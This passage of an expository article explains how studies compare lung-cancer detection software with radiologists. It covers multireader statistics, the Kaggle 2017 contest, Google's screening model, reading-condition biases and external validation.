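| Confidence needed for a mark | Nodules found | False marks | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 12 | 3 |

*EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a reader study of abdominal CT scans, points out that the curve's horizontal axis has no upper limit because a reader can always add more false marks. The area under the whole curve is therefore not a usable score. Researchers often quote one point on the curve, such as the 96.9% sensitivity at one false positive per scan in LUNA16.

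Researchers can also replace the horizontal axis of the free-response curve with the share of scans that have at least one false mark. This "alternative" free-response curve runs from 0 to 1 on both axes, so the area under it can serve as a score. Each scan counts once however many false marks it has. In a set of four scans, four false marks on one scan give a share of 25%, while one false mark on each scan gives 100%.

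People with many nodules count for more in the results than people with one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, which compares a neural network with human readers, corrects for this by weighting the nodules so that each person's weights add up to 1. Marks on the same scan may also be related, although simple statistics assume they are independent. In simulations, *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) found that a mild relationship between marks had little effect on the reliability of its confidence intervals.

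### Readers and cases as random samples

In the most common design, called crossed or factorial, every reader scores every case. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual size as 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it.

A crossed design needs fewer readings because a difficult case is difficult for everyone, so much of the effect of case difficulty cancels out in a comparison. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) calculated that, for comparing two imaging methods, eight radiologists who each read 134 cases with both methods (2,144 readings) give the same statistical power as 20 radiologists who each read 135 cases with only one method (2,700 readings).

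Researchers then have to decide whether the conclusion applies only to the radiologists in the study or to similar radiologists in general. They have to make the same choice for the patients. Multireader multicase analysis normally treats both groups as random samples from larger populations.

This choice has a large effect on how many cases a study needs. Hillis and Schartz start from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta with two kinds of MRI. They calculated how many patients a similar study with five radiologists would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05:

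| The conclusion should apply to | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Other radiologists and other patients | 213 |
| Other patients, but only these five radiologists | 126 |
| Other radiologists, but only these patients | 166 |

The smaller numbers are enough only because the conclusions are narrower. Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers too often publish studies without stating which conclusion they are drawing.

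*Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises how Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in an AUC. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own data to see how much the result varies, but they resampled the cases and not the readers. The resulting standard error was too small because it left out the differences between radiologists.

### Two methods for the same analysis

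Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz developed one of the two standard methods, and Obuchowski and Rockette developed the other. Both determine whether the difference between two "tests" is large compared with the variation that readers and cases cause. The tests can be two kinds of scan, or the same scans read with and without software.

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method first works out how much each case contributes to a reader's AUC. It leaves out one case at a time, recalculates the AUC and computes a "pseudo-value" for the missing case:

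pseudo-value = N × (AUC with all cases) − (N − 1) × (AUC without this case),

where N is the number of cases. In the example with five nodules, the AUC is 0.83. Without the cancer that scored 40, all remaining pairs are in the right order and the AUC rises to 1, so this cancer's pseudo-value is 5 × 0.83 − 4 × 1 = 0.17. Without the cancer that scored 70, the AUC falls to 0.67, which gives a pseudo-value of 1.5. A low pseudo-value means that the reader handled the case badly. The five pseudo-values average 0.83, the original AUC.

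Doing this for every reader and test gives a table of pseudo-values. An ordinary analysis of variance then divides the variation in the table into parts due to the test, the readers, the cases and their combinations. Researchers still use the method regularly, for example in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which compared readings with and without AI.

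The Obuchowski-Rockette method works with the AUCs directly. It treats the AUC of reader j with test i as a sum:

AUC(i, j) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + τR(i, j) + ε(i, j).

Here μ is the overall average and τ(i) is the effect of test i, which researchers want to know. R(j) is how much better or worse reader j is than other readers, and τR(i, j) is how much more reader j gains from test i than other readers do. The last term, ε(i, j), is measurement error. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022) attributes it to the random selection of cases and to readers, who may judge the same image differently on another day.

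The errors in different readers' AUCs are correlated. If a study happens to include many obvious cancers, every reader's AUC will be too high. The Obuchowski-Rockette method therefore estimates this correlation, often with the same leave-one-out procedure, and accounts for it in the significance test. With that procedure and a crossed design, the two methods are equivalent, but Obuchowski-Rockette also works for other designs.

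Software fits into this framework as a special kind of reader. A finished program normally gives the same scan the same score every time, and researchers usually want to evaluate that one program rather than a sample from a population of programs. Its AUC still depends on which cases are in the test.

### Why more radiologists are not enough

The Obuchowski-Rockette model also gives the uncertainty of the radiologists' average AUC. For r radiologists who read the same cases with one test, the variance of the average is

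[Var(R) + Var(τR) + Var(ε) + (r − 1) × Cov₂] / r,

where Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors on the same test, the part of the error that they share because they read the same cases. The formula is easier to interpret in this form:

Cov₂ + [Var(R) + Var(τR) + Var(ε) − Cov₂] / r.

The second part approaches zero as the number of radiologists, r, grows. Cov₂ stays the same because the additional radiologists read the same scans.

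For the MRI study, Hillis and Schartz give an error variance of 0.00080 and a correlation of 0.429 between two readers' errors, so Cov₂ is about 0.00034. The table assumes that the two reader terms, Var(R) and Var(τR), add up to 0.001, so radiologists' true AUCs typically differ from the average by about 0.03. It also assumes that doubling the number of patients halves the error variance and Cov₂, which is roughly true.

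| Radiologists | Standard error with 114 patients | Standard error with 228 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 11 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0.019 | 0.013 |

Eleven radiologists reading scans from 228 patients give a more precise average than any number of radiologists reading scans from 114. With 114 patients, the 95% confidence interval always extends at least about 0.036 on either side of the average.

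A comparison on the same scans is more precise than this suggests, because obvious cancers raise both the radiologists' and the software's scores, so part of the error cancels out. Even with unlimited radiologists, the difference between the two methods in the MRI study would have a standard error of about 0.014. Hillis and Schartz found that with only three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

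### The Kaggle competition of 2017

One of the larger tests of lung-cancer software against radiologists used programs from a public contest, Kaggle's Data Science Bowl 2017. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* that the contest offered $1 million in prizes and that 394 of the 1,972 teams completed all phases. AuntMinnie's *Chinese team wins machine-learning competition* reports nearly 18,000 submissions.

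The scans came from the NLST, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive. Teams received 1,397 labelled scans for training, 362 of them from people who developed lung cancer within a year. They could check their progress on a public test set of 198 scans, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The winners were decided on a final set of 506 scans, which teams received only after submitting their models.

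The organisers scored the entries by log-loss instead of AUC. When a program assigns a person a cancer probability of p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the person has cancer and −ln(1 − p) if not. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better, and a program that answers 50% for everyone scores 0.69. For a person with cancer, the penalty is 1.2 if the program assigns a 30% probability and 4.6 if it assigns 1%. Log-loss therefore depends on the probabilities themselves and penalises confident mistakes heavily, while AUC depends only on their order.

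The top three entries had nearly equal scores. The team grt123 won with 0.39975, followed by Julian de Wit and Daniel Hammack (JWDH) with 0.40117 and the company Aidence with 0.40127. On 506 scans, these differences are almost certainly too small to show which program was best.

The public test set was a poor guide to the final result. Among the top ten teams, the rank correlation between public and final scores was 0.39, and two of the ten had done worse on the public set than if they had given every patient a 50% chance of cancer. The public leaderboard also showed log-loss to five digits, and one participant used these to work out the true label of all 198 scans. Several others did the same and got perfect scores that didn't measure their software's accuracy. The final set had no such leak, which is a good reason to trust it more.

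A test can also be too easy because its scans overlap with the training data. In *Towards radiologist-level cancer risk assessment in CT lung screening using deep learning*, Trajanovski, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2018) trained a model on NLST scans and reported that it did better than the winners of the Kaggle competition. They tested it partly on Kaggle scans, whose origin the organisers had not disclosed, and warned that some of these might also be in their training data. Overlap is quite likely because the Kaggle scans did come from the NLST, so the Kaggle results are weak evidence.

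### Three algorithms and eleven radiologists

In *Deep learning for lung cancer detection on screening ct scans*, Jacobs, Setio and colleagues (2021) compared the top three algorithms from a Kaggle competition with 11 radiologists on 300 scans. Half the scans came from the competition data and, according to Ridley in *Can AI help detect cancer on CT lung cancer screening exams?*, half came from the Pan-Canadian screening study. Each half had 50 scans with cancer and 100 without. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers, and the people without cancer had at least two years of follow-up scans.

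The radiologists and the algorithms each scored every scan on a continuous scale, and Jacobs and colleagues used multireader multicase analysis to compare them.

| Reader | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Difference from radiologists | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 radiologists, average | 0.917 (0.889 to 0.945) | | |
| grt123 | 0.877 (0.842 to 0.910) | −0.040 | .02 |
| JWDH | 0.902 (0.871 to 0.932) | −0.015 | .29 |
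| Aidence | 0.900 (0.870 to 0.928) | −0.017 | .26 |

All three algorithms scored lower than the average radiologist, but the difference was statistically significant only for grt123. The difference can be significant even though grt123's confidence interval overlaps with the radiologists', because each interval describes the uncertainty in one score, while the P value is for the difference between scores on the same scans, where part of the error cancels out.

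The contest's winner had the lowest AUC of the three algorithms, but that doesn't show it was the worst. The scans and scoring method differed from the contest's. Jacobs and colleagues also compared each algorithm with the radiologists, and a significant difference for one algorithm but not for another doesn't show that the two algorithms differ.

More radiologists would have made the radiologists' average AUC only somewhat more precise. Ridley reports that individual AUCs ranged from 0.841 to 0.944, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.03. Based on the variance formula, the interval around the average would have shrunk from about ±0.028 to an estimated ±0.02 with unlimited radiologists. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only 300 scans.

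A single AUC for two sets of scans can also be misleading. Half of all the pairs it is based on compare a cancer from one study with a cancer-free scan from the other. If an algorithm generally gives higher scores to scans from one study, perhaps because of the scanners, its pooled AUC can be lower than its AUC in either set alone. The pooled AUC also can't show whether the algorithm did better on scans from the trial it was trained on than on the others.

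### No significant difference is not equivalence

The P value of .29 for JWDH means that if the algorithm and the radiologists were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 29% of such studies. It doesn't mean that they are equally good, or even that this is likely. A study with few cases will usually fail to find a significant difference even if there is one, so software can look "comparable" to radiologists just because the study was small.

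Trajanovski and colleagues call their model comparable to six radiologists who scored 99 scans. If about a third of the scans showed cancer, as in the larger set they came from, one radiologist's AUC would be uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so a substantial difference between the model and a radiologist could easily go undetected.

Confidence intervals for the difference are more informative. In the MRI study, one method's AUC was 0.044 higher than the other's, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.088 (P = 0.0517). Hillis and Schartz point out that if a difference of 0.08 matters to patients, this result neither establishes an important difference nor rules one out.

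The P values for the Kaggle algorithms allow a rough calculation of these intervals. JWDH could be anywhere from about 0.043 worse than the average radiologist to 0.013 better, and Aidence from about 0.047 worse to 0.013 better. Jacobs and colleagues' description of the algorithms' performance as "close to that of radiologists" is reasonable, but calling them as good as radiologists would overstate the results.

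Researchers need a non-inferiority test to show that software is accurate enough. They first choose a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. The test assumes that the software is worse than radiologists by at least this margin. Researchers can reject that assumption only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (software minus radiologists) lies above the negative of the margin.

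Both JWDH and Aidence would have passed with a margin of 0.05, although Aidence only just, and both would have failed with a margin of 0.03. The neural network in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* was at worst about 0.03 below the radiologists on size-matched Danish nodules, so it would pass with a margin of 0.05 and fail with one of 0.02. Because the verdict depends so heavily on the margin, researchers have to set it before they see the results. With a wide margin, a reader can even be both non-inferior and significantly worse, for example if the interval runs from −0.04 to −0.01 and the margin is 0.05.

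Strict margins require large studies. In one example, Hillis and Schartz assume a margin of 0.03 and a new test that is truly 0.02 better than the old one. Proving non-inferiority then takes about as many readers and cases as detecting a difference of 0.05. If the two tests are truly equal, the study has to detect a difference of only 0.03, so its standard error must be 40% smaller.

An acceptable AUC margin is also hard to choose. A loss of 0.05 means one more pair in twenty is ranked in the wrong order, but this doesn't translate directly into missed cancers or unnecessary scans. Margins for sensitivity and specificity at a planned threshold are easier to judge.

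### The average radiologist and the best one

Jacobs and colleagues compared the algorithms with the average of the 11 radiologists. All three algorithms had AUCs between those of the weakest radiologist (0.841) and the best (0.944). An algorithm that beat the average could still be worse than several of the radiologists, so what a clinic would gain or lose by using it depends on who reads its scans now.

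Comparing software with the best radiologist in the study is also a problem because the top score is partly luck. An approximate formula that Hillis and Schartz recommend gives a standard error of about 0.02 for one reader's AUC on these 300 scans. If all 11 radiologists were equally skilled, their AUCs would probably still span 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, about half the range that Jacobs and colleagues observed. In van Riel and colleagues' study, the best reader on one of two sets of benign nodules was the worst on the other. To test software against the best radiologist, researchers should identify that person on one set of scans and make the comparison on another.

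The best of the 394 contest entries probably did well partly by luck on the final test scans, so it is likely to perform somewhat worse on new scans.

### Equal AUCs with different errors

Two imaginary programs both have an AUC of 0.85. Program A gives 70% of the cancers higher scores than any other scan, but can't distinguish the remaining 30% from the scans without cancer. Program B gives 70% of the scans without cancer lower scores than any cancer, but can't distinguish the remaining 30% from the cancers.

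| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 73% | 33% |
| Specificity at 97% sensitivity | 10% | 71% |

Program A would be useful for picking out people who need urgent tests, but nearly useless for deciding which scans nobody needs to look at, because it would have to keep nine out of ten cancer-free scans for review to catch 97% of the cancers. Program B has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Real programs differ less than these two, but their curves can cross in the same way. Some researchers therefore report a partial AUC, which covers only the range of thresholds a screening programme might use.

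An AUC can also improve without a clear change in decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, readers gave each case a continuous score and a yes-or-no decision about recalling the patient. With AI assistance, their AUC rose modestly, but the accuracy of their decisions did not change significantly.

The Kaggle algorithms gave each person a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of a lung cancer diagnosis within a year, but they had no operating point. Ridley reports that, according to Jacobs and colleagues, developers would still have to calibrate these scores and researchers would have to find suitable thresholds before clinics could use them.

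Averaging radiologists' operating points can make the radiologists look worse than they are. Suppose one radiologist has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and another has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Both measures average 77.5%. But the two radiologists could be equally skilled and use different thresholds on the same ROC curve. If that curve has the usual smooth shape, it also passes through a point where sensitivity and specificity are both about 83%. Software operating at that point would appear to beat the average radiologist by more than five percentage points on both measures, even though it is no better than either radiologist. A fairer comparison sets the software to each radiologist's specificity in turn and compares the sensitivities.

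## What the human readers were allowed to see

A radiologist in a screening programme compares the new scan with earlier ones, knows some of the person's history, searches both lungs and picks a category that determines what happens next. An observer study can change any of this. The third premise is that these changes don't disadvantage the radiologists.

Many studies give readers only one scan per person, so they can't tell whether a nodule has grown, and some also leave out the person's history. Other differences from clinical practice make the task easier. Radiologists in LUNA25's *Reader Study* get one scan, the person's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter, so they don't have to find or measure the nodule. Readers may also have unlimited time.

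The answers readers give in studies also differ from those they give at work. *Docs are ROCs* criticises nodule-detection studies that ask for a score out of 100, because radiologists at work report only whether a nodule is present or absent and have no experience with such a scale. Readers in a study also know that their missed cancers and false alarms won't harm any patient.

Unusual reading conditions affect the radiologists' performance but not the software's, as long as the software receives the same images.

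### The laboratory effect

Radiologists may read scans differently in a study than at work, a difference researchers call the laboratory effect. The main evidence comes from mammography, where screening services keep records of who read which images.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to all of them. Their recall decisions were, on average, significantly better in the clinic than in the experiment (P = .035), and the radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01). If the same is true of chest CT, observer studies underestimate radiologists and exaggerate the differences between them.

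Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suspected that earlier studies of this kind had made unfair comparisons, because radiologists sometimes had extra images or detection software in the clinic but not in the experiment. They asked ten expert readers from an Australian screening service to each reread 200 examinations from their own past work, with no time limit. Five readers did this twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, with earlier mammograms available both times. The other five read in the laboratory without earlier mammograms.

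Soh and colleagues measured agreement with the original decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was almost the same in the clinic (0.72) as in the laboratory (0.73), and it was 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier images. Another five readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so even 0.69 isn't far below what readers' own inconsistency allows. *Radiologist Self-training* also reports no significant overall difference between settings for 335 Australian radiologists, who read mammogram test sets at workshops or in their own clinics.

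Soh and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than at work, the opposite of the 2008 result. The way they chose cases weakens this evidence. They tried to include ten cancers that each reader had found at work and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed sensitivity at work at about 50% for those cancers. A reader who normally finds more than half of such cancers would be expected to improve on a second reading. The five readers who read one of these sets twice had a median sensitivity of 70% both times.

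The laboratory effect therefore occurred in at least one careful experiment, but its size and even its direction probably depend on what the experiment withholds from readers. Earlier images are the best-documented example. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies found that earlier mammograms improve specificity without changing sensitivity. Earlier scans would probably have a similar effect in lung screening, where a nodule that hasn't changed for a year is reassuring.

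### Google's model and six radiologists

*End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019), the best-known comparison of software with radiologists in lung screening, reports how radiologists and a Google model performed with and without earlier scans. The model does more of the radiologist's job than a program that scores one marked nodule.

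The model consists of three neural networks. One analyses the whole scan and learns from whether the person had pathology-confirmed cancer, without anyone marking where. Another searches for suspicious regions and learns from boxes drawn around lesions. The last combines the whole-scan analysis with two of these regions, each inside a much larger block of tissue about 90 mm across, and produces a single cancer risk for the person. A diagram in *Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* (Nishino, 2020) shows that the system also outputs a risk category and the location of the suspected cancer.

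If there is an earlier scan, the model centres the old and new blocks on the suspicious region and compares them. If it found nothing suspicious on the earlier scan, it roughly aligns the blocks using the centre of the lung. If there is no earlier scan, it fills that input with zeros.

Ridley reports in *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans* that the data came from 14,851 NLST participants, 578 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within the one-year follow-up. The developers used 70% of the participants for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The AUC was 0.944 on the 6,716 test cases.

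They also tested the model on 1,139 cases from Northwestern Medicine, an American academic medical centre, and Ridley reports an AUC of 0.96 for these cases. The original paper gave the number of cases as 1,739, but *Author Correction* (Ardila, Kiraly and Bharadwaj, 2019) changed it to 1,139. Only 27 of the cases were cancers, so the AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way.

Six American radiologists with an average of eight years' experience read part of the NLST test data and assigned Lung-RADS categories. According to Ridley, they could see each person's demographic details and clinical history, which the model did not use. They read single scans from 507 people and, for 308 people, read a scan alongside the previous year's.

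Without earlier scans, the model outperformed all six radiologists. Its false-positive rate was 11 percentage points lower and its false-negative rate 5 points lower. For example, if the radiologists called 30 of 100 cancer-free scans positive, the model would call 19 positive. With earlier scans, the model and the radiologists performed equally well. Ridley reports the 11% and 5% reductions for the comparison with earlier scans, but Ardila and colleagues' abstract clearly gives them for the comparison without earlier scans.

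The model's advantage plausibly came from withholding the earlier scans, and the larger reduction in false positives fits the evidence from mammography. But the two comparisons used different numbers of people, and the cases may also have differed in difficulty. Ridley gives the model's AUC as 0.96 without earlier scans and 0.93 with them, even though the earlier scans gave it more information. The finding that the model and the radiologists performed equally well with earlier scans is also weaker with 308 people than it would be with 507. To measure the value of earlier scans, the same radiologists would have to read the same cases with and without them, with enough time in between to forget the cases.

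The 11% would probably be smaller in a real programme. People without nodules, who are the easiest cases, make up a smaller share of the public NLST data than they did of the trial. Ardila and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with extra weight on these participants.

Google funded the study. Most of the authors worked for Google and owned its stock, two others were paid consultants, and another's laboratory received Google funding. They did not release the code because, they said, it depended too much on internal tools, but they did publish the model's and radiologists' results for every case.

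Colin Jacobs, who led the comparison of the Kaggle algorithms with radiologists, and Bram van Ginneken published a critique. According to Radboudumc (2019), the Dutch medical centre where both work, they thought the claim that the model performed similarly to or better than radiologists was too strong. They called the model promising but wanted further validation. They added that programmes could use it only if screening guidelines accepted recommendations from "black-box proprietary AI systems". Both critics had commercial interests of their own, through funding and royalties from MeVis Medical Solutions for lung-screening software. Ardila and colleagues had themselves written that such models could help clinicians "if clinically validated", so there was little disagreement about validation.

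### Lung-RADS categories against a continuous score

The Google model produced a continuous score, while the radiologists had to use Lung-RADS categories, which limited what they could express. A radiologist who finds a 5 mm solid nodule on a first scan unusually suspicious has to put it in category 2, and two nodules in the same category count as equally suspicious even if the radiologist is far more worried about one of them.

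Ardila and colleagues set three thresholds for the model to match the probability of cancer in Lung-RADS categories 3 and above, 4A and above, and 4B or 4X. In one of their examples, the radiologists had put a scar in category 4B and the model put it in the lowest group. In another, the radiologists' measurements of a cancer ranged from 7 to 12 mm and they assigned it to category 3 or 4A, while the model put it in the highest group. Such comparisons are relevant to screening because programmes use Lung-RADS, but they test the radiologists and the rules together. Any advantage for the model may therefore be due more to weaknesses in the Lung-RADS size limits than in the radiologists' judgment.

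Radiologists also don't always follow the rules strictly. ecancer's *Cancer risk in nodules detected at follow-up lung cancer screening CT* (2021) describes a study of 185 people with earlier scans. Lung-RADS worked very well as radiologists applied it in practice, but applying it strictly moved some cancers to a lower category.

If researchers calculate an AUC from the categories, radiologists lose a little more. Suppose a radiologist's private degree of suspicion has an AUC of 0.95, with a smooth, symmetrical ROC curve, but the study records only four groups: categories 1 and 2 together, 3, 4A, and 4B or 4X. The results could look like this:

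| Categories called positive | Cancer-free scans called positive | Cancers called positive |
|---|---|---|
| 4B and 4X | 3% | 67% |
| 4A and above | 6.5% | 79% |
| 3 and above | 13% | 88% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.91. Most of the loss comes from the lowest group, which contains 87% of the cancer-free scans and 12% of the cancers. About one in ten pairs of a cancer scan and a cancer-free scan falls entirely within this group. Each of these pairs is a tie and counts as half correct, even if the radiologist could have told the two scans apart, whereas a continuous score has no such ties. Ardila and colleagues avoided this loss by comparing sensitivity and specificity at each threshold.

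Averaging the radiologists can lower their apparent performance further. *Docs are ROCs* shows how much this can matter, using a well-known skin-cancer study. The dermatologists' average sensitivity and specificity lay below the software's ROC curve, but a summary curve fitted to all 22 dermatologists had an AUC of 0.97, against the software's 0.94. Averaging can't fully explain Google's result, since the model also did better than each of the six radiologists individually.

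### Readings recorded during a trial

Researchers can avoid the laboratory effect by using the readings that radiologists made during the trial, instead of asking for new readings of old scans. Those radiologists were screening real people, very few of whom had cancer, with whatever earlier images were available.

Ardila and colleagues compared their model with the trial's radiologists on the 6,716 NLST test cases. For cancer within a year, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 77.9% and a specificity of 90.1%, and the model had 83.7% and 95.0%, according to Ridley. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. Because the NLST predates Lung-RADS, the researchers worked out the Lung-RADS categories afterwards from what the radiologists had recorded. The human figures therefore show how well Lung-RADS works on old nodule measurements from radiologists who did not use it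 to make their decisions.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the trial's readings more directly in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, although for chest X-rays. They ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program trained on images from South Korean hospitals, on the first X-rays of 5,485 NLST participants. Some of the researchers worked for Lunit, which makes the program.

The nodule-detection test compared the program with the trial's radiologists on 577 of the X-rays. The table separates digital X-rays from computed ones, which use a plate that a machine scans after the exposure.

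| X-rays | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, radiologists | Specificity, software | Specificity, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.2% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Digital | 96.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Computed | 77.8% | 86.1% | 78.8% | 90.4% |

Overall, the software and the radiologists performed about equally. The software's specificity was significantly higher than the radiologists' on digital X-rays and significantly lower on computed X-rays, so the overall result depends heavily on how many of each type the test contains. The reference standard may also have favoured the radiologists, because the two radiologists who decided which X-rays showed nodules could see what the trial's radiologists had recorded.

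The cancer results don't have that weakness, because they are based on whether each person was diagnosed with cancer within about a year. Of the 5,485 people, 48 were. The radiologists had flagged 41 of them and the software flagged 36, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .13). The software's specificity was clearly worse, at 83.3% against the radiologists' 91.5%, which means about 910 false alarms instead of 460.

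In their abstract, Yoo and colleagues emphasise a sensitivity of 94%, which counts only the 34 cancers visible as nodules on the X-ray. They also conclude that the software can help improve cancer detection. The software found three cancers that the radiologists had missed, but the study did not test radiologists using it.

In the recorded readings, the trial's radiologists gave yes-or-no answers without confidence scores, so researchers can compare the software with them only at the radiologists' threshold. The radiologists also followed the trial's 4 mm rule, which may partly explain their low specificity.

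### The six radiologists' readings, used again

Ardila and colleagues published their readers' answers, so others can compare new software with the same six radiologists. *Beyond Size and Growth*, a December 2025 preprint by Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, makes this comparison for a system that finds nodules and estimates their risk of cancer. Most of the authors work for and own stock in Median Technologies, which is developing the system as a commercial product and has filed for patents on parts of the method.

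| Comparison | People | Cancers | Software's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's six readers, no earlier scans | 460 | 52 | 0.976 | 0.885 |
| Google's six readers, with earlier scans | 282 | 24 | 0.967 | 0.893 |
| Median's own readers | 481 | 132 | 0.975 | 0.89 |

The software used only one scan per person throughout, so the result in the second row is more impressive than Google's, where the model only matched the radiologists. But this comparison differs from Google's in several ways.

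The radiologists' AUCs come from Lung-RADS categories, and Bodard and colleagues acknowledge that these AUCs are uncertain because there are only six categories. Using so few categories probably lowers the AUCs only slightly. Under the same assumptions as in the example above, a radiologist whose finer judgment had an AUC of 0.976 would score about 0.95 with four groups and 0.97 with six. This explains perhaps 0.01 to 0.02 of the 0.09 gap. The rest could reflect better software, the Lung-RADS size rules or the choice of cases.

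Bodard and colleagues excluded cancers that their software is not designed to assess, including those that appear only as hazy nodules, those larger than 30 mm, and those in the central chest outside the lung tissue. They also excluded cancers that their own radiologists could not locate on the scan. They removed the same cases from the results of both the software and the six radiologists, but the six had been reading for all kinds of cancer, and some of the large masses were probably easy for them. In a minority of cases, the software scored a different scan from the one the radiologists had read, usually another reconstruction from the same visit.

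The reported P values, all below 0.0001, deserve little weight because Bodard and colleagues drew 5,000 bootstrap samples and applied a t-test to them as though each were a separate measurement. Drawing more samples would make the P values even smaller without adding any patients. A rough calculation from the number of cancers suggests that the gap of 0.09 without earlier scans is still unlikely to be chance. The result with earlier scans is much less certain because it is based on only 24 cancers.

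For the last row of the table, Bodard and colleagues recruited 20 radiologists and had four of them read each scan. They call this group "4-radiologists", but the number of people whose scans each radiologist read ranged from 5 to 297. Eight of the 20 had at most two years of postgraduate experience. None received clinical data, and all were told to assume that every scan came from a 60-year-old male smoker. They scored each nodule from 1 to 10, so Lung-RADS did not constrain them. Bodard and colleagues concede that the design is statistically weaker than a standard multireader study and say they are conducting one.

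An AUC of 0.89 may be a fair estimate of how these readers perform under these conditions, but it isn't a good estimate for experienced screening radiologists. The newer group, who read without the Lung-RADS rules, didn't perform noticeably better than Google's readers, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the newer group had less information and included many junior radiologists.

### Software that also receives an earlier scan

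If earlier scans help radiologists, they should also help software. Venkadesh and colleagues tested this in *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023). Their previous network, which used a single scan, had performed about as well as radiologists on Danish nodules. They trained a new network on 10,508 NLST nodules, 422 of them malignant, to estimate three-year cancer risk from a current and an earlier scan.

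They tested it on size-matched nodules from two other trials. The two scans were one year apart in the Danish trial and two years apart in the Italian MILD trial.

| Method | Danish trial: 129 nodules, 43 malignant | MILD: 126 nodules, 42 malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Network with both scans | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Network with the current scan only | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| PanCan model | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Both improvements over the single-scan network were statistically significant (P = .002 and P = .01). RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Performs Better at Classifying Lung Nodules* illustrates the benefit with a case from MILD, a 78-year-old man whose part-solid nodule remained stable and was benign. The single-scan network rated the nodule high-risk, while the network with both scans rated it low-risk.

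No radiologists took part, so the study doesn't show whether software is better than a radiologist when both have two scans. Grand Challenge's *Deep learning to estimate pulmonary nodule malignancy risk* lists the network's inputs as the two scans, the time between them and the nodule's coordinates. A screening radiologist isn't given the coordinates.

In Bodard and colleagues' study, by contrast, using the system's scores from two dates did not improve the AUC. The score from the latest scan alone had an AUC of 0.992 for individual nodules, compared with 0.989 for a formula based on how the score had changed. This doesn't contradict the 2023 study. Only 66 of Bodard's 3,707 nodules were malignant and the benign ones were not size-matched, so the latest scan already separated the groups almost perfectly and an earlier scan could add little. Bodard and colleagues also compared only the scores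 from the two dates, whereas the 2023 network could compare the images.

They also report that for slow-growing nodules, their software did at least as well on a scan taken a year earlier (AUC 0.908) as radiologists did on the later one (0.861). The radiologists were Median's own readers, who scored one scan per person and so could not see how the nodule had changed. For fast-growing nodules, those with a volume doubling time under 400 days, the radiologists did much better on the later scan (0.942) than the software did on the earlier one (0.768).

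## Moving a model from one screening population to another

The fourth premise is that the result holds in other populations. Most of the software in the comparisons so far was trained on NLST scans, which American centres took of heavy smokers in the 2000s. A programme that starts today has newer scanners and may admit lighter smokers. A network learns any pattern that separates cancers from benign nodules in its training data, and some of those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Researchers usually check for this with an external test, running the finished model on scans from a different trial or hospital.

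### What differs between archives

Some of the differences are in the images. The Danish trial used one type of scanner, 1 mm slices and a sharp reconstruction filter. The NLST nodules that several groups use for training came from 22 scanners by four manufacturers, according to RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, and the NLST slices in *Auditing Sybil* (2026) were up to 2.5 mm thick. A 5 mm nodule spans five 1 mm slices but only two 2.5 mm slices, and thick slices blur its edge into the surrounding lung. The reconstruction filter, or kernel, turns the scanner's measurements into a picture. A sharp kernel brings out both edges and noise, while a soft one smooths both. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* notes that the risk scores of Sybil, a program that rates whole scans, change with slice thickness and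 kernel.

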